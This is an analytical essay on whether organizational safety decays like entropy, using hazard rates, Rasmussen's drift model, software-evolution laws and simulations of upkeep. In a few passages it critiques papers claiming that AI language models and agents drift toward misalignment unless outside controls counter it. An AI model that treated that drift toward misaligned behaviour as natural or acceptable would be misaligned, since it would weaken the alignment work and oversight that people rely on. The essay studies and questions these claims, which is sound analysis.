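# Is organizational safety decay a real law or a misapplied physics metaphor?

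## What does it mean to say that safety decays?

Safety decays when a serious accident becomes more likely over time because the safeguards against it have weakened. A safeguard is any rule, check, device, habit or institution that people set up to prevent a serious accident, from a guard rail to a national inspectorate. Many writers on accidents think that safeguards weaken over time, and some present this as a law on a par with the second law of thermodynamics, the principle that disorder in an isolated physical system never decreases. Whether such a law exists matters to anyone who has to rely on a safeguard for decades, such as at a nuclear plant or a company that builds artificial intelligence.

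A neglected smoke alarm is a small example of safety decay. A family buys one after a fire on their street and tests it every month. After a year or so, they rarely test it. One evening burnt toast sets the alarm off, somebody takes out the battery to stop the noise, and nobody puts it back. Daily life doesn't change, because a working alarm would also be silent on a night without a fire.

### The theorists

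The research behind the idea concerns sociotechnical systems, in which people, organizations and machines together do a job, such as running an airline. The sociologist Barry Turner studied official inquiries into British disasters and published *Man-Made Disasters* in 1978. According to *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on that work, his central idea was an "incubation period" in which events at odds with accepted beliefs about hazards accumulate unnoticed until some trigger exposes them. Charles Perrow's normal accident theory, presented in *Normal Accidents* (1984), emphasizes structure instead. It holds that complexity makes failures inevitable, and that extra warnings and safeguards add complexity and so may create new kinds of accident.

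Diane Vaughan's 1996 study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster introduced the concept of normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept departures from what they had expected as normal. In 1997, the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described in *Risk management in a dynamic society* how everyday work migrates toward the edge of what is safe, and compared workers' small adjustments to the jostling of molecules in a gas. Scott Snook added practical drift in 2000, the slow separation of daily practice from written procedure. Sidney Dekker's *Why we need new accident models* defined drift into failure as a slow, incremental movement of operations toward the edge of their "safety envelope", under pressure from scarcity and competition. Dekker published a book on the subject in 2011.

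Dekker has also described his own term, along with Vaughan's and Snook's, as references to Turner's incubation. The ideas are similar, but these writers do not all make the same claim, and a reader who treats them as equivalent can infer a stronger claim than some of them made.

### Four claims under one name

People who say that safety decays may have any of these in mind:

- Any system fails eventually.
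- The chance of an accident in the coming year rises as a system ages.
- Safeguards weaken unless someone keeps them up.
- Attention to safety rises and falls in cycles.

All four can be true of the smoke alarm. Eventually some house in the street will burn, even if every alarm works. The family with the missing battery is in more danger this year than last, and a new battery every autumn would have prevented that increase. Another fire nearby will prompt everyone to test their alarms again for a while. Only the increase in danger from year to year is decay in the strict sense.

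Perrow argued that some combination of small faults will sooner or later cause an accident in a system whose parts interact in ways nobody can foresee (complexity) and in which a disturbance spreads before anybody can step in (tight coupling). He called these accidents "normal" because they result from the system's structure, regardless of whether they are frequent or becoming more frequent. A *Book Review* on Ohio University's website quotes his comparison: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once."

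The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) summarizes the theory as one in which a major accident "becomes more rather than less probable over time". In one sense this is true of anything risky, because the chance that at least one accident has happened by a given date never falls as the date moves later. Someone who buys a lottery ticket every week becomes more likely to have won at least once, even though the chance of winning each draw stays the same. To tell whether the danger itself is rising, one needs a measure of the danger at a particular moment.

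### The hazard rate

That measure is the hazard rate, the chance of a serious accident in the next year given that none has happened so far. Reliability engineers use it for pumps and memory chips. *Assessing Product Reliability*, part of a statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards institute, traces the field back to nineteenth-century insurers who needed to set profitable premiums for ships and lives. The handbook compares the rate to a car's speedometer reading, which can change from one moment to the next. The calculation excludes units that have already failed.

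To get from the yearly danger to the long-run odds, one adds up the hazard rate over all the years so far. Engineers write this running total as H(t), the cumulative hazard. The chance S(t) of reaching year t without an accident is then

S(t) = exp(−H(t)),

a relationship that IEEE's *Hazard Function* also sets out. Three organizations that all begin at 1% a year show how much depends on the trend.

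In the first, the rate stays at 1% a year. Over 100 years the yearly rates add up to 1, and exp(−1) is 0.37, so the organization has a 37% chance of going a century without an accident. It will probably have an accident in that time even though its safety does not decay and it is as safe in the last year as in the first.

In another, the rate doubles every 20 years and reaches 32% a year by the end of the century. The rate then adds up to 0.01 × (20 / ln 2) × (2⁵ − 1), or about 8.9, over the century, which leaves a chance of roughly 0.01%.

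If the accident rate starts at 0.01 per year and halves every decade, its total over all time is 0.01 × (10 / ln 2), or about 0.144. The chance of never having an accident is therefore about 87%.

| Hazard rate | No accident in 20 years | In 50 years | In 100 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady at 1% a year | 82% | 61% | 37% | 0% |
| Starts at 1%, doubles every 20 years | 75% | 26% | 0.01% | 0% |
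| Starts at 1%, halves every 10 years | 90% | 87% | 87% | 87% |

So "everything fails eventually" is not a necessary truth, since it holds only if the total hazard grows without limit. It is fair to object that no real organization's danger shrinks toward nothing. But if the rate falls to one in ten thousand a year and stays there, an accident is certain in the long run, yet the average wait is 10,000 years, so the certainty is of little use to anyone planning for the next fifty. A hazard rate that starts above zero and keeps rising guarantees eventual failure, but eventual failure does not show that the rate is rising, because it can also happen when the rate is flat or falling.

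The table's 20-year column helps explain why the dispute has lasted. Among 100 organizations of each type, we would expect about 18, 25 and 10, respectively, to have had an accident by then, so a single organization with no accidents in 20 years could easily belong to any of the three groups. NIST notes that, in general, the precision of such estimates depends on the number of failures, so a test in which 5 of 10 units fail is more informative than one in which 2 of 1,000 fail. People most want to understand safety in organizations that rarely have accidents, and those are the hardest to classify.

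Even for machines, the failure rate can increase, decrease or remain constant, as the US Army Corps of Engineers notes in its engineering letter *ETL 1110-2-560*. For most hardware, the rate starts high and falls quickly, stays level for a long time, then rises as materials wear out. Engineers call this the bathtub curve. NIST adds that most systems spend most of their lives in the level stage. Anyone who claims that organizations decay needs a reason to place them in the final stage. A young organization that is still discovering its mistakes might well be in the first stage, where danger falls with age.

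NIST reserves "hazard rate" for things that fail once and leave the population. It uses a different measure for things that people repair, because a repair can leave a system as good as new, better, or worse. An airline usually keeps flying after a crash, so for an organization the hazard rate describes the wait for the first serious accident. What happens after that depends on what people change.

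### Weakening, upkeep and cycles

Rasmussen's argument mostly concerns safeguards that weaken without upkeep, meaning the continuing training, inspection, repair and enforcement that restore them. Hazardous plants have several layers of defense, so a breach in one layer has no visible effect and people may not notice it. Rasmussen concluded that such defenses are likely to degenerate when pressure to cut costs dominates. Safety campaigns can counter that pressure, but only while people sustain them. In *A New Approach to Risk Analysis*, an MIT doctoral thesis, Marais (2005) attributes the imbalance to different time horizons. Managers can measure performance within months, but they can observe safety only indirectly and over years.

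This claim describes two opposing forces, weakening and upkeep, but doesn't specify which is stronger. The hazard rate stays level if upkeep matches the weakening, and falls if people also learn from small failures and add better safeguards. All three organizations in the table could therefore have safeguards that would deteriorate without upkeep.

Breaking a rule also does not always increase danger. Rasmussen observed that workers almost never follow instructions to the letter, even in nuclear plants, and that their departures often look quite rational given the workload and the time available. Where the written procedure was clumsy or wrong, practical drift may leave the hazard rate unchanged or even lower it. Marais raises a related objection to Vaughan. When engineers found unexpected wear on a shuttle part in the years before *Challenger*, the discovery gave them new evidence about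 a danger that had been there from the start but did not increase that danger. This seems right as a point about definitions, since the estimated hazard rate can rise while the actual rate stays the same. But Vaughan's mechanism can still raise the actual rate, because people who have learned to live with one anomaly may put off the next repair.

Cycles cause a different kind of mistake, because part of a cycle looks just like decay. Suppose the hazard rate swings smoothly between 0.2% and 1.8% in a 20-year cycle, with an average of 1%. The chance of no accident in a century is 37%, the same as for the steady organization. But an observer who arrived at the low point and left ten years later would have seen the hazard rate grow ninefold. Turner's account gives a reason to expect such swings. Public inquiries follow the disaster and the rescue, along with what Turner called cultural readjustment,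 in which people revise their beliefs about the hazard and the precautions they take. Another incubation can then start from the revised beliefs. If each readjustment restores as much safety as the previous incubation wore away, safety rises and falls indefinitely with no trend.

### What a law would need

A law of safety decay would have to specify the quantity that changes, the direction of the change, and the conditions under which the law holds. It would also have to be possible to describe observations that would refute it.

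The hazard rate is the natural quantity to measure, but serious accidents are rare, so researchers often have to use substitutes such as overdue inspections or the safety margin, which is the distance between how people run a system and the edge where an accident becomes likely. A substitute is useful only if it moves with the hazard rate, and showing that takes separate evidence. Rasmussen's account of migration specifies the direction (toward the edge) and the conditions (strong pressure to save money and effort) fairly well. It specifies the quantity less well, since the paper offers no general scale for the distance to the edge. Rasmussen also wrote that migration is "very likely", so one organization that held its position would not refute the claim, but a large share of organizations doing so would.

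The claim that any system fails eventually cannot be refuted, because an organization that has gone eighty years without an accident can always be said not to have failed yet. One could, however, test the claim that the hazard rate rises by following a group of organizations from their founding, whatever became of them, and checking whether accidents grew more frequent among those that met the stated conditions. Accident reports cannot replace such a study. Perrow remarked, in a passage that *Barry Turner* reproduces, that investigations examine only systems that failed and leave out those with the same characteristics that did not, a problem statisticians call selection on the outcome.

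A law can meet these demands without the exactness of physics. Social scientists also speak of laws that hold "other things being equal", or *ceteris paribus*. For example, economists say that a rise in demand raises the price of a good, and they do not abandon this law when a government freezes prices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) explains that such laws are usually false without the qualification, because other factors interfere, but that adding it may reduce them to the claim that something happens except when it doesn't.

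The hedge can mean two things. Sometimes it requires only that other factors stay the same, as in the claim that, other things being equal, more alcohol in a driver's blood raises the probability of a crash. Researchers can test a claim like that by random assignment, even without a list of everything else that matters. In other cases the hedge requires that disturbing factors be absent, as when astronomers say that planets move in ellipses provided that no force except the sun's pull is strong enough to matter. "Safeguards weaken unless someone keeps them up" is a claim of the second kind, with upkeep as the disturbing factor. It clearly risks being empty, because if an organization has stayed safe for forty years, a defender of the law can always answer that its upkeep must have been good.

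In 1995 the philosophers Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed treating the hedge like a cheque, as a promise to explain every exception by some factor for which there is independent evidence. The defender of safety decay would then have to cite training hours, inspection records or staffing levels that an outsider could have counted without knowing the accident record. Marc Lange, another philosopher, illustrates what happens without such a promise. A runner claims to be able to run a four-minute mile and after each failure adds an exception, first for this track and then for sunny Tuesdays in March. Listeners soon realize that the runner has not committed to anything.

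Independent evidence of what causes the exceptions may not be enough to establish a hedged law. Earman and Roberts, two philosophers who doubt that anyone can give such laws precise truth conditions, offered the mock law that all spherical bodies conduct electricity, other things being equal. Whenever a sphere fails to conduct, its molecular structure explains why, and one can check that structure independently. The mock law therefore passes Pietroski and Rey's test, although roundness has nothing to do with conduction. Age could be just as irrelevant in a law of safety decay. Old organizations have been through more budget cuts, mergers and changes of leadership than young ones, and these events might cause all the damage.

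James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock's account of such generalizations suggests the missing test, which is whether a relationship still holds when an intervention changes one factor and leaves the rest alone. For safety, that means finding cases in which upkeep changed for reasons unconnected with the danger, and checking whether accidents followed. A version of the law that could pass this test would be roughly that the hazard rate rises year by year where upkeep, measured separately from the accident record, stays below a stated level. A group of organizations that let their upkeep lapse for decades without having accidents more often than before would refute it.

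## Where does the comparison with physics come from, and does it hold?

The idea that safety decays gets some of its authority from physics. Rasmussen made a fairly modest comparison between workers and gas molecules, but later writers applied the second law of thermodynamics to whole organizations.

### Rasmussen's map of work

Rasmussen started from disasters that people tend to blame on human error. Court reports on several of them, including the chemical leak at Bhopal and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, convinced him that the mistakes behind each disaster were connected. Many people in different departments had each been trying to save money or time, and none of them could see how their choices combined. He argued that if one mistake had not set off the accident, another very likely would have later.

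Rasmussen's model treats a job as a space of possible ways to do it. A truck driver, for example, can choose how fast to go, how long to rest and how carefully to tie down the load. The space has three boundaries, which mark where the company fails financially, where the workload becomes unacceptable and where the work stops being safe. Managers push for efficiency (the "cost gradient") and workers look for easier methods (the "effort gradient"). Each gradient is a steady push toward the safety boundary. Surfing Complexity's blog post *Transgressing the boundaries* points out that people generally don't reach the other two boundaries, because the same pressures keep them away.

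Conditions at work also change from day to day, so people keep varying what they do. Rasmussen compared these variations to "Brownian movements", the erratic motion of molecules in a gas, which has no preferred direction. Varying their work helps people discover shortcuts, and the two gradients influence which ones they keep.

The direction of migration therefore comes from the pressures, and Rasmussen's prediction that work will "very likely" migrate depends on those pressures being strong.

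A physicist can describe a gas by its boundaries and gradients without following each molecule. Rasmussen used this comparison with thermodynamics to recommend that researchers describe work in the same way instead of listing individual errors. One can accept this advice without believing that safety decays.

The model also includes a "counter gradient", the push that safety campaigns exert away from the boundary. Since campaigns work only while they last, Rasmussen thought the struggle for a good safety culture "will never end", though people can keep succeeding at it. He had more hope for showing workers where the boundary lies and letting them practice near it. A wider safety margin might not last, since people adapt to it, as some drivers did when their cars got antilock brakes. He expected such adaptation to hold performance near the boundary in "a kind of 'homeostasis'", which is a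 steady state rather than a continuing decline. He also described fields, such as aviation and hotel fire protection, where designs became safer as people responded to each major accident.

David Woods, another safety researcher, treats the boundary as movable. According to Surfing Complexity, Woods studies how systems nearing the limit of what they can handle can extend that limit, an ability he calls graceful extensibility. If the boundary moves outward as fast as daily work approaches it, the safety margin stays the same.

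### From drift to entropy

*An Accident Theory that Ties Safety and Productivity Together* (EHS Today, 2002) sets out a stronger theory. Its author was Tania Mol, a management consultant in Western Australia who later published as Tania Van der Stap. Her Entropy Model divides risk into two kinds. Residual risk is the danger a firm cannot remove in the short term, such as the exposed blade of a circular saw. Entropic risk comes from the degradation of a firm's work practices, technology, physical surroundings and people.

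Mol begins with an imaginary firm that has no accidents and no risk. Real firms, she writes, are "subject to universal laws" that make all four factors degrade. As they degrade, the probability of an accident rises exponentially. The firm notices and takes corrective action, then sets up a maintenance program that brings entropic risk back to zero. If maintenance lapses, the degradation starts again.

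The model allows firms to become safer, although its language suggests that decline is inevitable. Maintenance removes entropic risk and long-term investment lowers residual risk, so a firm that does both becomes safer. Mol also compares a new company, which has modern equipment and inexperienced workers, with an established one that has worn equipment and a skilled, stable workforce. She expects the established company to have little entropy in its work practices, provided it has kept reviewing them. So even in her theory, a firm's age does not determine how far it has degraded.

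In *Safety & Entropy*, Grieve and Van der Stap (2020) extended the model to behavior and leadership, which they say degrade "unless managed proactively". Van der Stap (2025) developed it at book length in *Productive Safety Management*. In his *Book Review* of that work, Christopher Peace calls the case for entropy in safety controls persuasive, but wonders about confirmation bias because the book contains so much that he already believed. He adds that the book never defines risk, a serious omission in a theory that depends on distinguishing two kinds of risk.

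Others have invoked the second law directly. Moubray (2004), writing for maintenance engineers, presented it as "a scientific rationale for the existence of the maintenance function". The National Provisioner's *Battling the natural order of disorder* applied entropy to companies' food-safety culture. Starr, the commander of a US Air Force training squadron, wrote in the commentary *Entropy the natural order is disorder* that "every system in the universe" is either in maximum disorder or moving toward it.

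### What the second law says

In physics, entropy measures how many ways the parts of a system can be arranged without changing how the system looks from outside. The formula is S = k ln W, where S is the entropy, W is the number of these microscopic arrangements, and k is a constant. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system, one that exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings, never decreases.

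The reason is mostly statistical. If 100 gas molecules move freely around a box, the chance of finding all of them in the left half at a given moment is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. Gas that starts on the left therefore spreads out and, in practice, never goes back. The encyclopedia article *Entropy* explains that a system that is not isolated can lose entropy as long as its surroundings gain at least as much. For example, a freezer turns water into orderly ice while warming the kitchen.

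Starr's version omits the condition that the system be isolated, and without it the argument fails. Airlines are not isolated. They take in passengers, fuel, money, recruits, spare parts and reports of other airlines' accidents. When a mechanic replaces a worn brake, the aircraft becomes more orderly, but total entropy still rises because the mechanic's body and the factory that made the part give off heat. Total entropy also rises if nobody replaces the brake. The second law is compatible with both outcomes, so it cannot be used to predict whether the brake will be replaced.

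Even as an analogy, an organization's entropy has to be a quantity, because the law it is compared with is quantitative. Nobody has defined an entropy of safety that people can measure and that rises with the hazard rate. Mol defines entropy as "the degradation of a company's system factors", so saying that entropy causes a firm to degrade is circular. She suggests audit results and equipment breakdowns as indicators, which are useful to track under any theory.

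In *How Many Ways Can This Go Wrong?*, Imans (2026) tries to quantify the idea. Users score a job on five sources of variety, such as how many people are working nearby and how well the written procedure fits the site, and combine the scores into an entropy index, χ. They score the organization's capacity to cope, Ω, in a similar way. The ratio χ/Ω indicates how stretched the work is. Imans says that the ratio is not a precise risk number and that high entropy is not a problem if capacity is also high. The index rises and falls with the day's work, so it lacks the one-way character that made the second law attractive as a comparison.

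Disorder is also a poor guide to danger. A hospital that gives every patient the same wrong dose is orderly, and a nurse who breaks the routine to question the dose may save lives. Rasmussen notes that civil servants can strike by following every rule to the letter. He also cites studies of aircraft carriers whose crews set aside their formal ranks when operations speed up and rely on overlapping roles that protect against errors.

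The same difficulty affects an entropy that really is measurable. Fadli (2025), in *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models*, builds on a proposed "Second Law of Intelligence", under which AI systems drift away from human goals unless people keep working to align them. Fadli sorts a language model's answers to a prompt into five types, including helpful and aligned, helpful but misaligned, and appropriate refusal. The "ethical entropy" of the answers is

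S = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers of type i. This is Shannon entropy, the standard measure of unpredictability in information theory, and it depends only on how mixed the answers are. A model that gave a harmful answer every time would score 0, exactly like a model that always gave a good one. A model that answered a borderline question safely half the time and appropriately declined the other half would score ln 2, or 0.69. The less-aligned models in Fadli's experiments averaged 0.70.

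Models with more safety training had an average entropy of 0.12, so the training does seem to have made their answers less varied. The evidence that entropy rises steadily is much weaker. Fadli assumed a constant rate of increase for the less-aligned models and reports 0.013 per step in simulations of 1,000 steps. At that rate, entropy would rise by 13 over a simulation, but entropy over five types of answer cannot exceed ln 5, or about 1.61.

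Cost pressure does not fit the second law either. Gas spreads through a room because spread-out arrangements vastly outnumber the others. A worker skips a check because skipping it saves twenty minutes and the manager praises fast work. These are incentives, and people can change them, for example by paying for the twenty minutes or fining the company for skipped checks. Rasmussen's picture is closer to marbles on a shaking, tilted tray. The shaking keeps the marbles moving, but they roll downhill because of the tilt, which people can reverse, just as they can change incentives.

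### More ways to go wrong than right

The best defense of the comparison leaves out heat and relies only on counting a system's possible arrangements. A complex system has far more unsafe arrangements than safe ones, so a random change to a safe system will probably make it less safe. Fadli applies this reasoning to AI models, arguing that their misaligned states vastly outnumber their aligned ones.

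Suppose a plant has 20 valves, each open or closed, and only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations is safe. If passing workers occasionally bump a valve from one position to the other and nobody ever checks, the plant will eventually spend only about a millionth of its time in the safe combination.

This tendency is real but conditional. *TherML* (2018), a paper on thermodynamics and machine learning, states the condition for Markov chains, processes in which the chances of the next state depend only on the present one. The probabilities of the states move toward a long-run pattern. Entropy is certain to rise along the way if that pattern is uniform, with every state equally likely, as it is with random bumps.

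An inspector changes the pattern. Suppose bumps displace 1% of the correctly set valves each month, and the inspector finds and resets 90% of the wrong ones. In the long run, each valve is wrong about 1.1% of the time (0.01 / 0.91), and all 20 are right about 80% of the time. A plant that started with its valves in random positions would become more orderly with these inspections. If the inspector then left, and bumps moved 1% of all the valves each month, right or wrong, the chance that all 20 were right would fall to about 8% within a year. With or without the inspector, only one of the plant's million combinations is safe, so the count alone does not determine whether the plant stays safe.

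Designers can also change the effect of neglect. On most trains, a loss of pressure in the brake pipe applies the brakes, so a leak stops the train. The brake system still needs repair, but its decay delays the train instead of making it dangerous.

The comparison with physics holds best for physical wear. Steel rusts and seals harden, and Moubray was right that this gives maintenance departments a reason to exist. The other items on Mol's list behave differently. Tired workers recover when they sleep, and practice makes them better at the job. A written rule usually loses its effect because people stop following it, for reasons that psychology or accounting can explain better than physics. Even the departure of experienced staff can accompany better learning. In the aircraft carrier studies that Rasmussen cites, the researchers were surprised to find that the navy's rapid turnover supported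 the learning that kept operations reliable.

The counting argument and the rust example both support the claim that safeguards weaken unless someone maintains them, but neither shows that maintenance must fall short. The claim that safety will decline needs a further reason, such as Rasmussen's point that managers under pressure to cut costs will neglect defenses whose failure nobody notices. That reason comes from economics and psychology, and it applies only where managers face that pressure.

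Liu (2026) openly accepts this limit in *Intelligence Entropy Principle and the ADE Stability Engineering Framework*. Liu applies entropy to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, and calls it an engineering principle, not a physical law. Liu assumes that disorder grows exponentially at a rate α without intervention and that outside controls reduce it at a rate γ. For an ideally capable AI model, disorder shrinks whenever γ is larger than α, and weaker models need stronger controls. This result comes from subtracting one assumed rate from the other and does not establish which is larger in practice.

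### Lehman's laws of software

Software is a good place to test a law of decline because code does not physically wear out. In the 1970s Manny Lehman, then at IBM, worked with Laszlo Belady on laws of how large programs change. Salon's *A unified theory of software evolution* (2002) gives an early wording of one law, in which a system's entropy increases with time "unless specific work is executed to maintain or reduce it". A later wording replaces entropy with complexity, which researchers can at least try to measure.

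*Research trends in structural software complexity* (Mens, 2016) describes the mechanism. As developers add the features users want, the parts of the program come to depend on one another in more ways. The program becomes harder to understand and change, and its quality suffers unless someone simplifies it. As in Rasmussen's model, the pressure comes from people who want something, in this case users.

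Tests of the law have had mixed results. Mens reports that one commercial program grew more complex across its releases, and nobody restructured it. The Mozilla web browser became simpler after a redesign and then stayed that way as it grew, measured by how much its parts depended on one another. The largest comparison that Mens describes followed 108 fairly small open-source projects:

| Complexity over time | Projects | Growth in size |
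|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 53 | 43 did not grow |
| Rose | 38 | not stated |
| Fell | 17 | 11 grew |

The 43 projects that neither grew nor became more complex are a weak test of the law, because it concerns programs that people keep developing. The 11 that grew while becoming simpler are stronger evidence against decline. Complexity also tended to converge on a similar level across all the projects, which suggests it levels off.

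A defender of the law could argue that somebody must have worked to simplify those 11, but that argument is weak without a separate record of the work. The commercial program and Mozilla are more informative, because researchers knew whether anyone had restructured the code. Complexity rose without restructuring and fell after it. Two cases prove little, but they fit a law that complexity grows unless people work to reduce it, and they don't support a law that it grows regardless.

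The law's original evidence was narrow. *The Divine Software Engineering Comedy* (2025), a satire on the field, complains that Lehman drew eight laws from a single system and that researchers have added none in the decades since. According to *Information-Theoretic Detection of Unusual Source Code Changes* (2025), Lehman recognized that another of his laws, on smooth growth, might depend on the software practices of the time. The same paper calculated entropy from source code and found that its spread increased over time, although some long runs of changes were attempts to reduce it.

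*The Secret Life of a Process Description* (2014) comes closer to safety rules because it applies Lehman's law to a rulebook, the V-Modell, which is a written standard for running development projects. Over 604 versions, the V-Modell grew from about 850 entries to more than 1,000. This growth may be a warning sign, since long rulebooks are harder to learn. But the entry count measures only the rulebook's size, and some additions may have covered cases that earlier versions missed.

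Who does the upkeep also matters. Mens reports that in Gnome, a family of open-source projects, core developers added less complexity than occasional contributors and removed more. Losing experienced people would probably harm a project like that, whereas turnover seems to have helped the navy's carriers.

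## What do models of erosion and upkeep predict?

Safeguards weaken and people restore them, so an organization's safety depends on how fast each process runs and how much luck varies from year to year. Simple mathematics can show what a given pair of rates implies, and computer simulations can suggest where the rates come from. The numbers in the worked examples are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in a real organization.

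### A margin that wears away

A hypothetical chemical plant has a safety margin of 10 units and will have an accident if the margin reaches zero. Pressure to save money reduces the margin by half a unit in an average year, but the change varies from year to year. The plant might gain one unit in a year when a strict new supervisor clears the backlog of repairs, and lose three in a year when several experienced operators retire.

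Call the starting margin m and the average yearly loss u. A third quantity, s, is the standard deviation of the yearly change, which measures how much a typical year differs from the average one. Mathematicians call this process a random walk with drift. The margin is certain to reach zero eventually, and the average wait is

m / u = 10 / 0.5 = 20 years.

Random variation spreads the accidents widely around that average without changing it. If s is 2, half of a large group of such plants will have an accident within a little over 14 years, and about one in ten will have had none after 40.

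The hazard rate, the yearly chance of an accident among plants that have not yet had one, starts near zero, climbs to about 7% around year 12, and then declines slowly toward 3%. The rate falls because plants with thin margins have accidents and leave the group, so the remaining plants are mostly lucky ones. Each of them still loses half a unit of margin in an average year. A researcher who found that old plants were no more dangerous than middle-aged ones therefore could not conclude that erosion had stopped.

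### Upkeep that gains ground

If upkeep outpaces erosion, the margin grows at some average rate g. Bad years can still use it up, most likely early on, before it has had time to grow. The chance that it ever reaches zero is

exp(−2gm / s²).

With g = 0.5, m = 10 and s = 2, the chance of an accident is exp(−2.5), or about 8%. The other 92% of plants never have an accident, however long they run. Halving the starting margin raises the chance of an accident to 29%, and doubling the random variation instead raises it to 54%.

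In the borderline case, where upkeep exactly cancels erosion on average, an accident is again certain. Half of the plants have one within 55 years, although the average wait is infinite because a few plants last extremely long. Accidents happen because nobody increases upkeep after a bad year. A plant that loses three units in one year starts the next year three units lower.

### Upkeep that responds

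Real upkeep usually does respond. An inspector who finds many overdue repairs orders more overtime, and one who finds none lets the crew go home. The margin then behaves as if an elastic band tied it to a set point, with a stronger pull the further it strays. Physicists developed the mathematics for this, the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, to describe particles jostled by molecules. In symbols,

dM = k(M* − M) dt + s dW,

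where dM is the change in the margin M over a short time dt, M* is the set point, k is the correction rate and dW is a random push. If k is one per year, upkeep removes about 63% of any shortfall within a year, apart from new pushes.

The pull and the pushes eventually balance, and the margin varies around its set point with a standard deviation of s/√(2k). The wait for an accident depends on how many of these standard deviations separate the set point from zero. For a plant that starts at its set point with a correction rate of one per year:

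| Distance from set point to accident | Average wait | Chance of no accident in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | about 10 years | under 0.1% |
| 3 standard deviations | about 87 years | 32% |
| 4 standard deviations | about 2,000 years | 95% |
| 5 standard deviations | about 140,000 years | 99.9% |

With s = 2, a plant whose margin settles around 5.7 units is four standard deviations from an accident. Its average wait for an accident is 2,000 years, compared with 20 for the eroding plant that started with 10 units. Once the process has settled, the plant's hazard rate is nearly constant, at about one divided by the average wait. The risk of an accident can therefore stay low without rising, even when pressures constantly wear at safeguards.

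But the same plant can lose its reliability quickly. If the random variation doubles, perhaps because the plant starts taking rush orders, the boundary is only two standard deviations away and the average wait before crossing it falls from 2,000 years to about 10. If the correction rate halves instead, perhaps because the company dismisses half of its inspectors, the wait falls to about 110 years. The average margin is the same in all three cases, so a manager who tracked only the average would not notice either change.

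The longest waits also depend on the assumption that disturbances are small, frequent and independent. If an earthquake that destroys the whole margin strikes once in 500 years on average, the plant's average wait cannot exceed 500 years, however good its upkeep. No company runs a plant the same way for 2,000 years, so an average wait of that length is best read as a risk of roughly one in 2,000 each year for as long as current conditions hold.

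This process resembles Rasmussen's steady state near the boundary if managers choose a set point with little margin. *Going Solid*, a paper on patient safety that uses Rasmussen's model, describes a hospital's operating point as always moving because its environment changes, and treats small movements as part of stability. Movement toward the boundary over a few months is therefore weak evidence of drift, which would require the set point itself to move.

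### Success as a cause of neglect

Researchers have used system dynamics, a method of simulating organizations, to explain why upkeep might fall behind. Their models consist of feedback loops, which are chains of cause and effect that lead back to where they began. A balancing loop counteracts change, as a thermostat does, and a reinforcing loop amplifies it. Some of the models are based on Rasmussen's map of work and reproduce the drift he described, but this is a weak test because their inputs include the pressures toward the boundary.

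In *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, Marais and Leveson diagrammed feedback loops that they considered common before accidents. In one, complacency, close oversight lowers the accident rate until people stop believing that accidents will happen. Oversight then looks costly and unnecessary, so the organization cuts training and inspection. The cuts seem harmless because accidents take time to follow. A related pattern, eroding goals, begins when a safety program shows no quick results. Managers under pressure lower its targets, and each reduction makes the next one easier.

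The diagrams have no numbers, so they show the direction of each influence but not which one prevails. Marais and Leveson start from the premise that defenses tend to degenerate, and they use the diagrams to explain how that could happen. They also draw loops that would prevent it, such as setting oversight by measured risk instead of recent accidents, or tying safety targets to an outside standard.

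The complacency loop is a balancing loop with a delay, so it doesn't imply a steady decline. Marais and Leveson illustrate this structure with a helmsman steering a heavy ship down a narrow channel. The ship responds late, so the helmsman turns the rudder too far and the ship swings from one side of the channel to the other. A society that tightens oversight after accidents and relaxes it after quiet years could swing in the same way.

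A simulation of NASA's space shuttle program did produce such swings. *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005), written after the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, starts with a simple model in which budget cuts and growing complacency reduce safety work. Risk in the model rises and falls repeatedly, and each rise begins unnoticed while the program seems to be doing well. The paper concludes that people should examine safety most carefully when a program looks very successful.

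Dulac and colleagues' larger model linked nine parts, including the age of the shuttles, the launch rate and the skills of the safety staff. Outside pressure drives much of the decline in the model. The part that allocates money to safety is supposed to give a constant amount when there is no schedule or budget pressure, and they checked that each part behaved as expected before connecting them. The model thus assumes that pressure reduces safety work and calculates the effects over time.

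In the model, giving more work to contractors barely changed the risk until NASA could no longer oversee them and integrate their work, after which the risk rose steeply. This rise was hard to foresee from the model's inputs, and earlier increases in contracting would have given managers no warning of it.

Dulac and colleagues also found that risk fell when safety decisions moved to an independent technical authority, a group of engineers outside the program's chain of command. This finding is weaker because they modeled the new authority as better reporting, better safety reviews and more power for safety staff. The result shows how much those improvements would help, but not whether a reorganization would produce them.

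### How a busy month becomes permanent

In one simulation, safety declines even though no equation makes it decline with time. *Preventing Accidents and Building a Culture of Safety* (Lyneis and Madnick, 2009) models a generic organization over 36 months. Safety procedures make each of its workers' tasks take longer. When work piles up, workers skip some procedures, and incidents become more frequent. Incidents include any abnormal event that could have led to an accident.

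Two balancing loops counteract erosion. Workers become more careful when they feel personally at risk, and managers enforce the rules when incidents exceed an acceptable level. Lyneis and Madnick tested both with a permanent 5% increase in work. With only the workers' added caution, the organization still had more incidents than before. With enforcement added, the incident rate returned almost to its old level, because managers insisted on the procedures and the organization hired enough people to carry them out.

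They then let the workload vary randomly around a constant average, with a standard deviation of 5%. Little changed until around month 20, when a chance surge of work started a slow decline that enforcement could not fully reverse.

The cause is understaffing that builds with each surge. During a surge, workers save time by skipping procedures, so each task takes less time than it should. The organization gradually adjusts its staff to the time that tasks actually take, with a delay of about six months. After the surge, it has too few people to follow every procedure, and the next surge starts from this lower staffing level. Random surges never gave the clear signal to hire that a permanent increase in work had given.

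The decline in this model depends on the assumption that staffing follows what people do instead of what the rules require. When Lyneis and Madnick had the simulated organization plan its staff as though everyone would follow every procedure, the random surges continued but the decline did not occur. The staffing target was now fixed, whereas before it had shifted a little with each bad month. Output per worker was lower, which is why managers might reject this policy.

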